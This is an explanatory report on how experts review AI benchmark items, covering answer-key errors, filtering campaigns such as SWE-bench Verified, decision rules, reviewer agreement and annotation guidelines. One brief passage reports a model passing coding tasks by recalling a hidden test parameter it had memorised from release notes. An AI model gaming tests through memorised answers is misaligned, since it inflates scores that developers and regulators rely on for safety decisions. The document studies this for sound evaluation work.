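# Expert human review in AI benchmark construction: guidelines, agreement between reviewers, cost, and comparison with labelling by language models

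## Benchmark items, answer keys and the people who check them

An AI benchmark is a standardized test for AI models. It has a fixed set of questions or tasks, an official answer or marking rule for each, and a method of turning the marks into a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to compare models and track progress over time. The results can have large consequences. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), poor results on a speech benchmark in 1987 helped bring on a long slump in AI research, and a neural network's win on the image benchmark ImageNet in 2012 set off the boom in deep learning.

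Benchmark scores mean little if the questions are ambiguous or the official answers are wrong. Benchmark builders therefore use expert human review, in which people who know the subject read the questions, throw out the bad ones and check the answers. This takes time and money, the experts disagree, and in 2026 auditors found many errors in benchmarks that experts had already checked. Some builders hand part of the checking to language models, the systems behind chatbots.

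### The parts of a benchmark

An *item* is one question or task, with everything a model needs to attempt it and a grader needs to mark it. The *answer key* is whatever the grader marks the response against, which may be a letter, a number, a set of software tests or a written grading rule. The score is usually the share of items the model gets right according to the key. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, note that the desired output is also called the "reference", "gold" or "ground truth".

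A multiple-choice item can be very short. In one, a speaker who can't find a spoon stirs their coffee with a pen and regrets it "because it got full of ink". The test-taker must choose whether "it" means (A) the pen or (B) the coffee. The answer key is B, and a program can score a response just by comparing two letters. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) report in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that most of the models they tried in January 2025 got this item wrong.

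Coding items need a different kind of key because a programmer can fix the same bug in many ways. SWE-bench takes its items from real bug reports in open-source Python projects, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example. A user of the algebra library SymPy reports that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The model receives the report and the unrepaired code, which it must edit to fix the bug. The key is two groups of tests that the model never sees. The first group fails on the old code and must pass after the edit; here it checks that `kernS` returns the right expression. The second group passes on the old code and must still pass after the edit, so a repair that breaks something else gets no credit.

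A grading rule can fail even when the official answer is right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem about the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight *P*. The model answered *P*/(3√6), which equals the official answer, √6*P*/18. The benchmark's automatic grader compared how the two expressions were written and gave the model zero.

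Many benchmarks draw their items from more than one source. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 43% contained items the builders had written by hand, 43% reused items from earlier benchmarks, 38% drew on human exams and other existing material, and 31% included items generated by a language model. Builders who reuse answer keys also copy the errors in them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, took 25 multiple-choice questions from a high-school statistics exam and reports that two had wrong keys. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced errors in newer benchmarks to older ones, whose labels the builders had copied without rechecking.

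### Filtering, labelling and grading

A *label* is any recorded judgment about an item or a response. Benchmark reviewers produce labels in three jobs, which are worth distinguishing because a person can do one well without having done the others.

Filtering means deciding whether an item is fair and answerable. For SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, OpenAI had developers judge whether each bug report gave enough information and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. They scored each judgment from 0 to 3, where a 2 or 3 meant that the item should be removed.

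Labelling an item means working out its right answer, but a reviewer may also find faults in the question or the written rationale. Vendrow and colleagues re-checked a collection that included an arithmetic item about 14 bags holding equal numbers of cookies, 28 cookies in all. The question was how many bags there were, but the key was 2 instead of 14. A reviewer can correct that key and keep the item. In another item, a farm has ten stalls in the first sentence and twenty in the second. A new key can't fix that contradiction, and Vendrow and colleagues removed items like it. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a re-check of the academic benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, also covers the rationale, which may contradict the official answer it is supposed to support.

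Programs do most of the grading (marking what a model wrote). Among the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% used exact matching for at least some of the scoring, 17% used a language model as judge and 13% used human ratings.

The *gold label* is the label that a benchmark's builders treat as correct once review is over. It can come from a professor, a majority vote or a language model, and it can be wrong.

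### Who does the checking

The *author* writes an item and its answer key. A *reviewer* checks them, normally before release. If reviewers disagree, an *adjudicator* may resolve the disagreement through discussion or make the final decision. Some projects skip adjudication and apply a fixed *decision rule*, such as a majority vote. An *auditor* checks the finished benchmark for errors that the others missed.

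SWE-bench is built from the work of programmers who were reporting and fixing bugs and did not intend to write a test for AI. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that such programmers write their tests to check one particular change, without considering other ways of making it. For SWE-bench Verified, three developers later reviewed each item separately. The decision rule used the most severe of their three labels, so a single serious objection removed the item. When OpenAI later audited a successor benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, five engineers reviewed each suspect task and sent their disagreements for further review, a process called adjudication.

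The people in these roles also differ in what they know. A benchmark's designers understand what they want to measure, but they may be attached to their items. Outside domain experts know the subject but have to learn what the benchmark is meant to measure. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's engineers carefully labelled 50 items, then used them as an entrance test for the 93 outside developers, who knew Python but not necessarily the projects. Ansari and colleagues matched reviewers more closely in the physics audit, assigning every problem to a physicist from its subfield.

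Crowd workers are members of the general public who do small paid tasks online. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used them to check suspicious labels in ten older datasets. Five workers saw each suspect example and said whether it showed the original label, an algorithm's suggested alternative, both or neither. This method suits questions that most people can answer, such as whether a photograph contains a tiger, but it would be little help with questions that need expert knowledge, such as those on condensed matter theory.

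### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how consistently repeated or independent judgments give the same label. A project can measure it directly by having two people do the same work, as Bean and colleagues did with 46 of the papers in their review. (Vendrow and colleagues instead use the word to mean whether a model gets easy questions right every time.) *Validity* is how well an item or label captures what it is meant to capture. High reliability does not guarantee validity, because several careful people can overlook the same thing.

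Reviewers can agree on a benchmark item and still be wrong, as one item in SWE-bench Verified shows. The bug report asks that a diagram-drawing tool take account of Python's type hints. The tests begin by importing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that comes from the original programmer's repair and appears nowhere in the report. If a model solves the problem perfectly but gives its function a different name, the tests crash before they run. Under the decision rule, one severe label would have removed this item, so all three reviewers must have judged it acceptable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) now presents it as a standard case of an unfair test. Northcutt and colleagues found that corrected labels were sometimes wrong even when all five crowd workers backed the correction.

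Validity also applies to the benchmark as a whole. Reasoning ability is what social scientists call a *construct*, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly. Researchers have to measure something else as a stand-in. In GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the stand-in is the share of final answers that exactly match the key. The stand-in could be poor even if every key were right. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, gave project maintainers code changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests and found that the maintainers would not merge many of them. The tests give highly repeatable results, but they do not cover everything a maintainer cares about.

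### What wrong keys do to a score

The basic arithmetic is simple. Let *e* be the share of items with a wrong key and *a* the share of items the model truly gets right. Let *m* be the chance that the model's response matches the key on an item where the key is wrong. Suppose each item has one right answer and the errors fall at random, so the model is as good on the badly keyed items as on the others. Then:

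score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *me*

The first term counts correct answers to items whose answer key is correct, and the second counts wrong answers that are marked correct because they match an error in the key.

Vendrow and colleagues found that about 5% of GSM8K questions were badly written or had wrong keys. If *e* is 5%, a perfect model can score only 95%, because it never gives a wrong answer and *m* is therefore zero. A model that is right 90% of the time and never matches a wrong key scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%. It falls 4.5 points short of 90% because the grader marked some of its right answers wrong.

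The assumption that a model never matches a wrong key is a simplification. If a model errs on 10% of four-option questions and spreads its errors evenly, it would choose the keyed option on about 3.3% of the wrongly keyed questions, which raises its score to roughly 85.7%. With only two options, every wrong answer matches a wrong key, and the score is 86%. The correction stays small as long as the model's errors are independent of the errors in the key.

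Errors in an answer key can have a large effect on scores when a model has learned to reproduce them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of scanned documents, estimates that 10.5% of the labels are wrong and discusses a result of 98.8%. If the test portion is as badly labelled as the rest, a model that gave only correct answers would score about 89.5%, and a model would have to reproduce at least about 89% of the wrong labels to reach 98.8%. About a third of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training data, so a model could reproduce some of the wrong labels from memory. *TamilEOT* (2026), which presents a dataset of Tamil telephone speech, reports that its own labels are about 97.1% accurate and notes that a model scoring much higher would be agreeing with the labellers' errors.

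OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes.

Random errors in the answer key affect comparisons between models much less than the scores themselves. If neither model matches the wrong keys, the gap between them shrinks by the factor 1 − *e*, where *e* is the share of keys that are wrong. With 5% of keys wrong, a 10-point lead becomes 9.5 points and the order stays the same. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) warns that on small enough subsets of its exam questions, differences smaller than the key's error rate reflect errors in the test rather than differences between the models. This is good advice for small subsets,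 where one or two wrong keys can decide the order. It would be too strict for a large benchmark with random errors, because both models lose marks on the same wrong keys and the losses mostly cancel.

### Errors among the hard items

Wrong answer keys tend to be more common among hard items, partly because authors and reviewers make more mistakes on difficult questions. Builders who want a hard benchmark also often keep the items that current models fail, and these include items where a correct answer was marked wrong because of a bad key. Guo (2026) measured this in *Hard or Mislabeled?* using ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which people have relabelled twice. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong.

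This matters particularly for strong models, as a hypothetical benchmark with 800 easy items and 200 hard ones shows. Strong models A and B answer every easy item correctly, and A gets 90% of the hard items right while B gets 80%. Weak models C and D get none of the hard items right, but C gets 70% of the easy ones and D gets 60%. We then make 50 of the 1,000 keys wrong, again assuming that no model's answer matches a wrong key.

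| Where the wrong keys are | A | B | A's lead | C | D | C's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wrong keys | 980 | 960 | 20 | 560 | 480 | 80 |
| 50, spread at random | 931 | 912 | 19 | 532 | 456 | 76 |
| 50, all in hard items | 935 | 920 | 15 | 560 | 480 | 80 |

If the errors in the answer key are spread evenly, every lead shrinks by 5%. If they are all in the hard items, the comparison between the weak models doesn't change, but A loses a quarter of its lead over B, because A and B differ only on those items. A's apparent failures also become misleading. In the last row, A misses 65 marks, 45 of them on items where its answer was right and the key was wrong.

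Wrong keys shrink A's lead more on two-option items, because a wrong answer matches a wrong key and B gives more wrong answers. In the last row B would gain 10 marks and A only 5, which cuts the lead to 10. In general, if *h* is the share of wrong keys among the hard two-option items, A's lead on them is multiplied by 1 − 2*h*. When *h* exceeds 50%, the factor is negative and the better model scores lower on these items. Land and Bikel use this reversal to look for wrong keys. Across 114 models, they search for items on which stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones do.

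It is less clear how often this changes real rankings. Guo rescored models on half of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an earlier model had failed to classify correctly. About a third of the images had no correct label, yet no model in the top ten moved more than two places after the labels were corrected. Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels of two image datasets did not change the order of models, although on ImageNet a further 6% of mislabelled examples would have put a smaller model ahead of a larger one. A ranking can therefore stay much the same even when the key has many errors, but scores are less robust, and some decisions depend on them.

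### Scores in safety decisions

Faulty benchmark items can affect safety decisions. OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework and states that benchmark results inform its decisions about deployment and safety. In 2024 it was using SWE-bench as one sign of whether a model had reached "Medium" risk for acting autonomously. OpenAI had the items reviewed because it suspected that bad ones were causing it to underestimate what models could do. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the filtered set. An easier mix of items could explain part of that rise, but scores also rose within each band of difficulty.

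Accurate answer keys also matter to regulators. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to be fundamental to deciding which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" under the European Union's AI Act. If a key marks correct answers wrong, a model can appear to be below a threshold it has crossed. Memorizing the key can instead inflate a model's score.

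## Who counts as an expert, and how experts filter items

In benchmark review, an expert is someone the builders choose as a reviewer for their proven knowledge of the item's subject. As proof, builders mostly look at credentials, years of practice, results on a qualifying test or familiarity with the particular material, and someone can be strong on one of these and weak on another.

### What counts as proof of expertise

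Credentials are the quickest evidence of expertise to check. For a benchmark on plant disease, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Like a Botanist*, recruited two botanists at PhD level and four at graduate level, all specialists in plant pathology. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recognition Is Not Grounding*, had two reviewers check the labels on figures from English, French and Greek company reports. Both held a professional accounting qualification, had at least five years' experience with international accounting standards, and had a professional command of French and Greek. An accountant who reads no Greek could not have checked the third of the excerpts that were in Greek. A credential usually covers a whole profession, so benchmark builders still have to check whether it covers the knowledge their items require.

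Years of practice matter most when builders want items that resemble real work, because no exam certifies that a task is realistic. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, draws its tasks from the work of professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a finished piece of work by a professional. Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and a résumé that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They then had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10% of applicants contributed tasks to the full set, and the average expert had 14 years of experience.

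These requirements are demanding, but most of them concern how well a person does their job rather than how well they review test items. A lawyer with 20 years in practice may fill in a missing fact from habit and never notice that the task omits it. A qualifying test checks reviewing skill more directly. For SWE-bench Verified, candidates had to judge real items that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled. But candidates pass such a test by agreeing with the engineers, even on items where the engineers are wrong.

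Familiarity with the material can make up for limited credentials. The reviewers for *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) were five members of the team that built it, all graduate students in computer science who did research on the safety of AI agents. Each item records an agent working through a task with software tools, and the model under test has to judge whether the agent behaved safely. The reviewers knew the failure categories well because their team had devised them. The risk is that people who help to write a category tend to read it as they meant it, and may approve a label that a newcomer would find ambiguous.

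A benchmark builder would most like to know how often a reviewer objects to flawed items and how often the same reviewer objects to good ones. Credentials and experience are indirect evidence of both rates. An entrance test measures both directly, though not very precisely. Suppose a test contains 20 flawed items and a candidate spots 12 of them. The candidate's estimated detection rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%. A test of that size will screen out careless candidates but do little to separate good reviewers from very good ones.

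Reviewers who know the subject can still miss flawed items. The three developers who approved the SWE-bench Verified item with the unguessable function name, `get_annotation`, all knew Python. To see the flaw, they would have had to compare the tests with the bug report line by line, which takes patience more than deep knowledge of software.

### Professional designers as reviewers

Expertise is harder to define in visual design, because there may be no correct answer for the expert to know. *FigmaEval* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on designing app screens in Figma, a program that professional designers use. The benchmark began with 84 public design files. An AI tool extracted the requirements from each file, and professional designers corrected the resulting briefs against the original. They checked that nothing was missing, that prices and quantities agreed across screens,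 and that several visually different designs could satisfy the brief. For example, the brief for a burger-ordering app requires a price, a portion control and a spice scale on the product page, but lets the agent decide how to arrange them.

Designers can settle most of those points by comparing two documents. Huang and colleagues also had professional designers judge the agents' finished work. The designers saw two anonymous designs side by side, in random order, and chose the better one, relying partly on taste.

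In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) measured how much designers' tastes vary. Twenty designers with at least a year's professional experience each compared the same 600 pairs of AI-generated phone screens. On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They agreed more on forms (72%) than on login screens or media players (54–57%).

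A year of experience is a low requirement, so more experienced designers might agree more often. But the designers' written reasons suggest that differences in taste matter more than experience. Some preferred dark screens and others light ones, and some wanted more on the screen while others wanted less. *UI-Bench* (2025), a similar benchmark for AI tools that build apps, uses paired choices because designers interpret rating scales differently. This removes one source of disagreement, but the designers in Peng and colleagues' study were already making paired choices, and their tastes still differed. A benchmark builder can therefore trust designers to filter briefs much as accountants filter accounting labels, but a majority vote between two layouts mainly shows which taste was more common on the panel.

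### How GDPval reviewed its tasks

GDPval's reviewers tried to fix weak tasks before considering dropping them, which makes sense when a task represents about seven hours of professional work. All 1,320 tasks had at least three human reviews, and the average was five.

OpenAI's models screened each submission first. They flagged tasks that did not belong to the stated occupation, tasks not done mainly on a computer, missing files, and requests that looked like five minutes' work. Patwardhan and colleagues told the experts to treat these flags as suggestions, and the models could not change a task.

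A generalist then checked that the task met the project's requirements. A second reviewer, from the same occupation as the author, judged whether the task was typical of the work and whether another member of the occupation could complete it with the material provided. This check addresses the experienced lawyer's tendency to fill in missing facts, because the reviewer does not share the author's memory of the original case. Finally, a third reviewer worked with the author through rounds of comments and revisions until the task was good enough.

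Patwardhan and colleagues chose these reviewers by the quality of the tasks they wrote, not by résumé alone. Every contributor had already passed the interview and the quiz. The researchers first read all the tasks themselves, then trained the people who consistently wrote good ones to review. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, who found and mentored others. The researchers kept checking tasks that reviewers had approved.

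Some ambiguity remained even in tasks that every reviewer had approved. When other professionals later graded work on the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, they rated 8.3% of the tasks as underspecified and 2.7% as overspecified. Some of these ratings may reflect ordinary differences of opinion about how much detail a colleague needs.

### The SWE-bench Verified campaign of 2024

In 2024, OpenAI removed bad items from SWE-bench without editing the rest. In its own testing, it had found some tasks that looked nearly impossible. In one, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user had noticed that a tool accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. The hidden test required the repaired code to issue a warning with exact wording, including the version number in which the setting would be removed. The programmers had settled on that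 wording in a later discussion, which isn't included in the model's input.

OpenAI worked with the SWE-bench team on the review campaign. The 93 developers received detailed feedback while training for the 50-item entrance test. They then reviewed 1,699 random test-set items, with time to get to know each codebase.

OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* describes how developers reviewed each item. A developer first opened the programmer's original repair and looked through the relevant code. The developer then read the bug report and imagined being an experienced engineer who had to fix the problem using only the report and the code, without asking questions. Developers could not use external links or the later discussion, because models would not have them. After scoring the report, the developer studied the original repair and its tests, then scored the tests.

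| Severity | The bug report | The tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a successful solution requires | They cover all possible solutions |
| 1 | There are gaps, but also a sensible interpretation | They cover most correct solutions but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | It is vague, and success could mean several things | They may reject some perfectly reasonable solutions |
| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | They are too narrow or too broad, or check for something else |

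The instructions give an example for every score, including the scikit-learn item as a 2 for its report and a 3 for its tests. Developers had to explain each score in at least 100 characters. They also estimated how long the repair would take an experienced engineer, flagged any other serious problem, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

This procedure has two weak points. The developers looked at the solution before judging whether the report was clear, and a vague report can seem clear to someone who knows the answer. The question about tests mainly covered valid solutions that the tests would reject. Tests that accept bad solutions got less attention, though developers could label them "too broad" or mention them under other problems.

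OpenAI removed an item if any of its three reviewers gave it a score of 2 or 3 or flagged another major problem. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the items for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair tests. In total, 68.3% of the items failed, so at least 31% were flagged for both. OpenAI acknowledged that the rule was probably too strict, but accepted this in return for more confidence in the remaining items.

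About 540 items passed the filter, and OpenAI published 500 of them. It kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take an engineer more than an hour and chose the rest at random, but the final set has only 45 of these long tasks. Long tasks made up about 22% of the 1,699 items, or roughly 377, so about 12% of them passed, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. Filtering therefore changed the mix of difficulty as well as the number of bad items. Long tasks may have had more flaws, or reviewers may have found more to object to in complicated items.

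### What a decision rule does to the items

The choice of decision rule can matter as much as the choice of reviewers. Let *s* be the chance that a reviewer objects to a flawed item, and *f* the chance that the same reviewer objects to a good one. Suppose also that the reviewers' mistakes are independent, so that one person's missing a flaw tells us nothing about whether the next person will miss it. If any one of three objections is enough to discard an item, then:

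share of flawed items caught = 1 − (1 − *s*)³

share of good items lost = 1 − (1 − *f*)³

If each of three reviewers independently objects to a flawed item with probability *s* = 60% and to a good item with probability *f* = 10%, removing every item that draws an objection eliminates 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of the flawed items and 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the good ones. Under majority vote, an item is removed only if at least two reviewers object. This eliminates 3*s*²(1 − *s*) + *s*³ = 64.8% of the flawed items and, by the same formula with *f* in place of *s*, 2.8% of the good ones.

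For adjudication, suppose also that every objection goes to a senior reviewer, who upholds 90% of the justified objections and 10% of the unjustified ones. These rates are hypothetical, but an adjudicator has an easier job than a first reviewer because the objection points to the supposed problem. The table applies each rule to 1,000 items, 300 of them flawed.

| Decision rule | Flaws caught | Good items lost | Items kept | Flawed share of items kept |
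|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 60% | 10% | 750 | 16% |
| Discard if any of three objects | 93.6% | 27.1% | 530 | 3.6% |
| Discard if two of three object | 64.8% | 2.8% | 786 | 13.4% |
| Discard if all three object | 21.6% | 0.1% | 935 | 25.2% |
| Send any objection to an adjudicator | 84.2% | 2.7% | 728 | 6.5% |

Majority vote does little here to catch more flaws. Three reviewers catch 65% where one would catch 60%, and most of the benefit comes from wrongly rejecting fewer good items. If each reviewer caught only 40% of flaws, a majority would catch 35%, fewer than a single reviewer. Majority vote works well when most reviewers judge an item correctly, but they often miss subtle flaws in hard items.

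Adjudication does better in this example because it loses about as few good items as majority vote and catches many more flaws, but the adjudicator has to review about 470 of the 1,000 items. It takes less work to have two people review every item and call in a third only when they disagree, as Li and colleagues did for ATBench. If the third person is no better than the first two, the results are the same as a majority vote of three, and the third reviewer sees only 27% of the items in the example. As with majority vote, a flaw that both of the first two reviewers miss stays in the benchmark.

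OpenAI kept the highest of the three severity scores, which is equivalent to rejecting an item if any of three reviewers objects. Keeping the middle score would have been equivalent to a majority vote. The strict rule was suitable because OpenAI wanted only 500 of its 1,699 items. It would have been a poor choice for GDPval, where each rejected task would have wasted a day of a professional's work.

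The 68.3% discard rate depends on the reviewers' error rates as well as on how many SWE-bench items were flawed, so we cannot infer the number of flawed items from it alone. If the reviewers had the error rates in the example, about 62% of the items were flawed, and so were about 12% of those that survived. If each reviewer instead wrongly objected to 25% of good items, the rule would discard 58% of the good items, and a discard rate of 68.3% would mean that only 29% of all the items were flawed. To find out which estimate is closer, someone would have to re-examine samples of both the discarded and the surviving items. OpenAI's 2026 audit did find flawed items among the survivors. OpenAI also released the reviewers' individual labels, so other researchers can apply a majority vote and see which items it would have kept.

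All these figures hold only if reviewers miss flaws independently of one another, which real reviewers rarely do, because they read the same guideline and often have similar training. Suppose that nobody on the panel can notice 30% of flaws, and that each reviewer catches six in seven of the rest. Each reviewer still catches 60% overall, but three reviewers under the strict rule now catch 69.8% of flaws instead of 93.6%, and adding more reviewers cannot raise the figure above 70%. Majority vote catches 66%, so the strict rule has lost most of its advantage.

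Wrong objections can overlap in the same way. If every reviewer wrongly rejects the same 10% of good items, the strict rule loses only 10% of them. When reviewers share the same mistakes, a strict rule therefore removes fewer bad items, and also fewer good ones, than the simple formula gives.

Qian and colleagues had each expert save a complete set of judgments before seeing the other's. This stops one reviewer from following the other, but it doesn't correct a blind spot they share. Choosing reviewers with different knowledge can help with that, as GDPval did with a generalist and a specialist. A second review is also not always independent. *LONGBANANA* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 46,700 human labels for an image generation benchmark. All of them went through a second review and expert adjudication, but only 15% received a second label from someone working independently,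 so agreement between independent reviewers can be measured only on that 15%.

### Reviewing every item or only a sample

When a benchmark has thousands of items, many builders have experts check only a sample. How much this weakens the benchmark depends on what the experts find in the sample.

Li and colleagues reviewed all 1,000 items in ATBench. Language models had generated the records and their labels, and automatic filters had removed the obvious failures. Every item was labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and each unsafe item had three more labels, for the source of the risk, the agent's mistake and the resulting harm. The reviewers changed only 5 of the safe-or-unsafe labels, but they changed 165 of the finer labels, across 129 of the 497 unsafe items (about a quarter).

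A random 10% sample would have contained about 13 of those 129 items, enough to show that the finer labels were unreliable, but would have left the other 116 uncorrected. The chance that the sample would have missed all 5 wrong safe-or-unsafe labels is about 0.9⁵, or 59%.

Full review does not make every label right, however. Li and colleagues later had three graduate students independently label 50 of the unsafe items. Their labels for the agent's mistake matched the final ones only 67% of the time, although the full review had changed just 13% of those labels. Some of the 14 categories are hard to tell apart. The students also had to choose labels unaided, whereas the reviewers decided whether the record supported an existing label, and it is easier to accept a reasonable label than to arrive at the same one independently.

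The labels in MultiFinGround, a finance benchmark by Qian and colleagues, came from companies, which have to tag the figures in their reports with standard accounting concepts. Its two experts reviewed a 10% sample of the items for each task and corrected or excluded the faulty ones. The other 90% kept their automatic labels. In the first task, a model must pick out the financial figures in a passage or table and classify them. The experts corrected 1.3% of the numbers they checked for this task (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 1.9%).

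That is a low error rate, but a typical item contains more than 30 numbers, and 14.5% of the items needed at least one correction. If the unreviewed items are similar, about 170 of the remaining 1,176 contain at least one wrong label.

Qian and colleagues rescored their main models on the reviewed items with both the old and the new labels, and no score moved by more than 1.4 points. Because they drew the sample at random, the errors in the other 90% probably have a similarly small effect on average scores. They note that this does not show the unreviewed labels to be correct. Researchers can rely on the sample to compare overall scores, but to study why a model failed on a particular table, they need to check that table's labels first.

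Sampling works less well for small groups of items. Qian and colleagues stratified their sample, drawing 10% of the items from each combination of language and format so that no group was left out. For the first task, this gives about 42 of the 415 Greek tables, enough to learn a good deal about them, but only about one of the seven Greek text passages, which is almost useless for assessing Greek text.

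Finding no flaws in a sample doesn't show that the whole benchmark has none. Suppose that experts check a random sample of 100 items from 1,000 and find nothing wrong. If 28 of the 1,000 were flawed, the experts would still find no flaws about 5% of the time. The builder can therefore say, with the usual 95% confidence, only that no more than about 28 items are flawed.

Auditors can also check a sample to test an earlier full review. *EgoIntent* (Pan, Wong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 3,014 short steps from first-person videos, in which a model must work out what the person is trying to do. People wrote all the labels, and reviewers went over them several times. Auditors then checked a stratified sample of 756 steps, found problems in 32 (4.2%), and corrected them. At the same rate, about 96 of the 2,258 steps outside the sample would also have problems.

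The true rate could be higher, because auditors miss faults too. If these auditors caught 60% of the faults and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be about 7%. An ordinary confidence interval does not cover this error, because it reflects only the chance involved in sampling items and is calculated as if the auditors' judgments were correct.

Benchmark builders can find more errors for the same effort by sending experts the items that look suspicious. Sakib and colleagues had 24,950 plant images, too many for six botanists to annotate fully. One AI model described the visible symptoms in each image, and a second flagged descriptions that differed sharply from its own reading. The botanists checked all the flagged images and another 5,000 chosen at random. Sakib and colleagues report that 93.8% of the descriptions were free of critical errors. If that rate held for the whole collection,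 about 1,500 descriptions would have contained a critical error before correction.

The flagged images should contain more errors than usual, so they are useful for finding mistakes but not for estimating how common mistakes are. The random images give a fair estimate of the error rate and are the only way to find out how many errors the second model failed to flag.

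## Annotation guidelines: what they contain and how they are written

An annotation guideline is the set of written instructions that reviewers follow when they label items. A gap in it can cause every reviewer on a panel to overlook the same thing.

### The parts of a guideline

Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, distinguish the annotation scheme, which defines the available labels, from the guideline, which explains when to use each one. Guidelines for crowd workers often fit on the task screen, while those for complex projects can run to many pages. The guideline for *EvidenceOutcomes* (2025), a dataset in which annotators marked the outcomes measured in clinical trials, has 15 main rules. They cover when and how to mark an outcome, which outcomes count, what details to include, which terms to leave out, and practical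 matters such as cross-references.

The guideline has to specify what the reviewer is judging. If reviewers are told only to decide whether an item is "correct", one may check the question and another the answer key. OpenAI avoided this in SWE-bench Verified by having reviewers score the bug report and the tests separately.

Guidelines also have to list the labels, and the right number is hard to guess. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts judging answers to clinical questions agreed more about correctness when they used finer-grained labels, but finer labels did not reliably improve agreement on the other qualities they judged. *CQA-Eval* recommends choosing the number of labels through a pilot or a survey of the annotators.

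Each label needs a definition and, if possible, a test the reviewer can do to find out whether the label applies. For example, "underspecified" could be defined as "lacks information needed to solve the problem", and the reviewer could test for it by trying to solve the problem using only the text provided.

Examples show reviewers how to apply the definition. In *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), annotators go through the rules clause by clause, with positive and negative examples where available, and study common ambiguous situations. Borderline examples are probably the most useful, since most reviewers would label clear cases correctly anyway.

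Reviewers also need to know what evidence they may use, such as the answer key, a web search or their own inferences. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), researchers read papers and recorded how the human labelling in each was organized. They could use only explicit statements for some details, but had to make an informed judgment for others. They agreed closely on stated facts such as pay, but much less on matters they had to infer, such as how expert the labellers were.

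Finally, a guideline should give reviewers an option when they can't decide, such as choosing an "uncertain" label or passing the item to someone else. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, recommends sending deadlocks to a neutral expert, so that the person who argues longest doesn't settle the label.

### Guidelines, rubrics and prompts

Guidelines, rubrics and prompts are different things, though people sometimes use the words loosely, and a benchmark can have all three. *EHR-BENCH* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a Chinese benchmark of recruitment tasks. Three recruitment experts used guidelines to confirm its labels, checking each one against the original evidence.

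A grading rubric sets out what earns marks in a response, so it is part of the answer key. When a tested model writes a job description for EHR-Bench, another model marks it with a rubric, and that mark counts for 40% of the score. EHR-Bench gives models fixed Chinese prompts for each task.

A builder can paste a guideline into a prompt and have a model do the labelling. A human reviewer who finds a rule unclear can usually ask about it during training, but a model labeller often has only the text. Clear wording therefore matters more for rules that people might have sorted out in conversation.

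### The writing cycle

The first draft of a guideline is rarely right, so builders have reviewers try it out, study the disagreements, revise the draft, and test the new version before finalizing it. *Thomson* recommends checking the draft for gaps that are common in guidelines before involving any experts.

The pilot tests the guideline, so builders should be ready to throw its labels away. At least two reviewers label the same items without seeing each other's work. *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus* (2026) suggests a representative sample of 40 to 50 texts. *SPOT* (2025), a dataset of French Facebook comments, used just ten difficult cases and three annotators for its pilot, before one of the lead authors labelled 43,305 comments.

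A small random sample can miss the difficult cases. If one kind of hard case makes up 2% of the items, a random pilot of 50 has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of containing none, and a pilot of 20 has a 67% chance. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend filling the pilot with corner cases, because reviewers may have to relabel earlier items if a rule changes late. However, agreement on a deliberately difficult sample is a poor guide to agreement on ordinary items.

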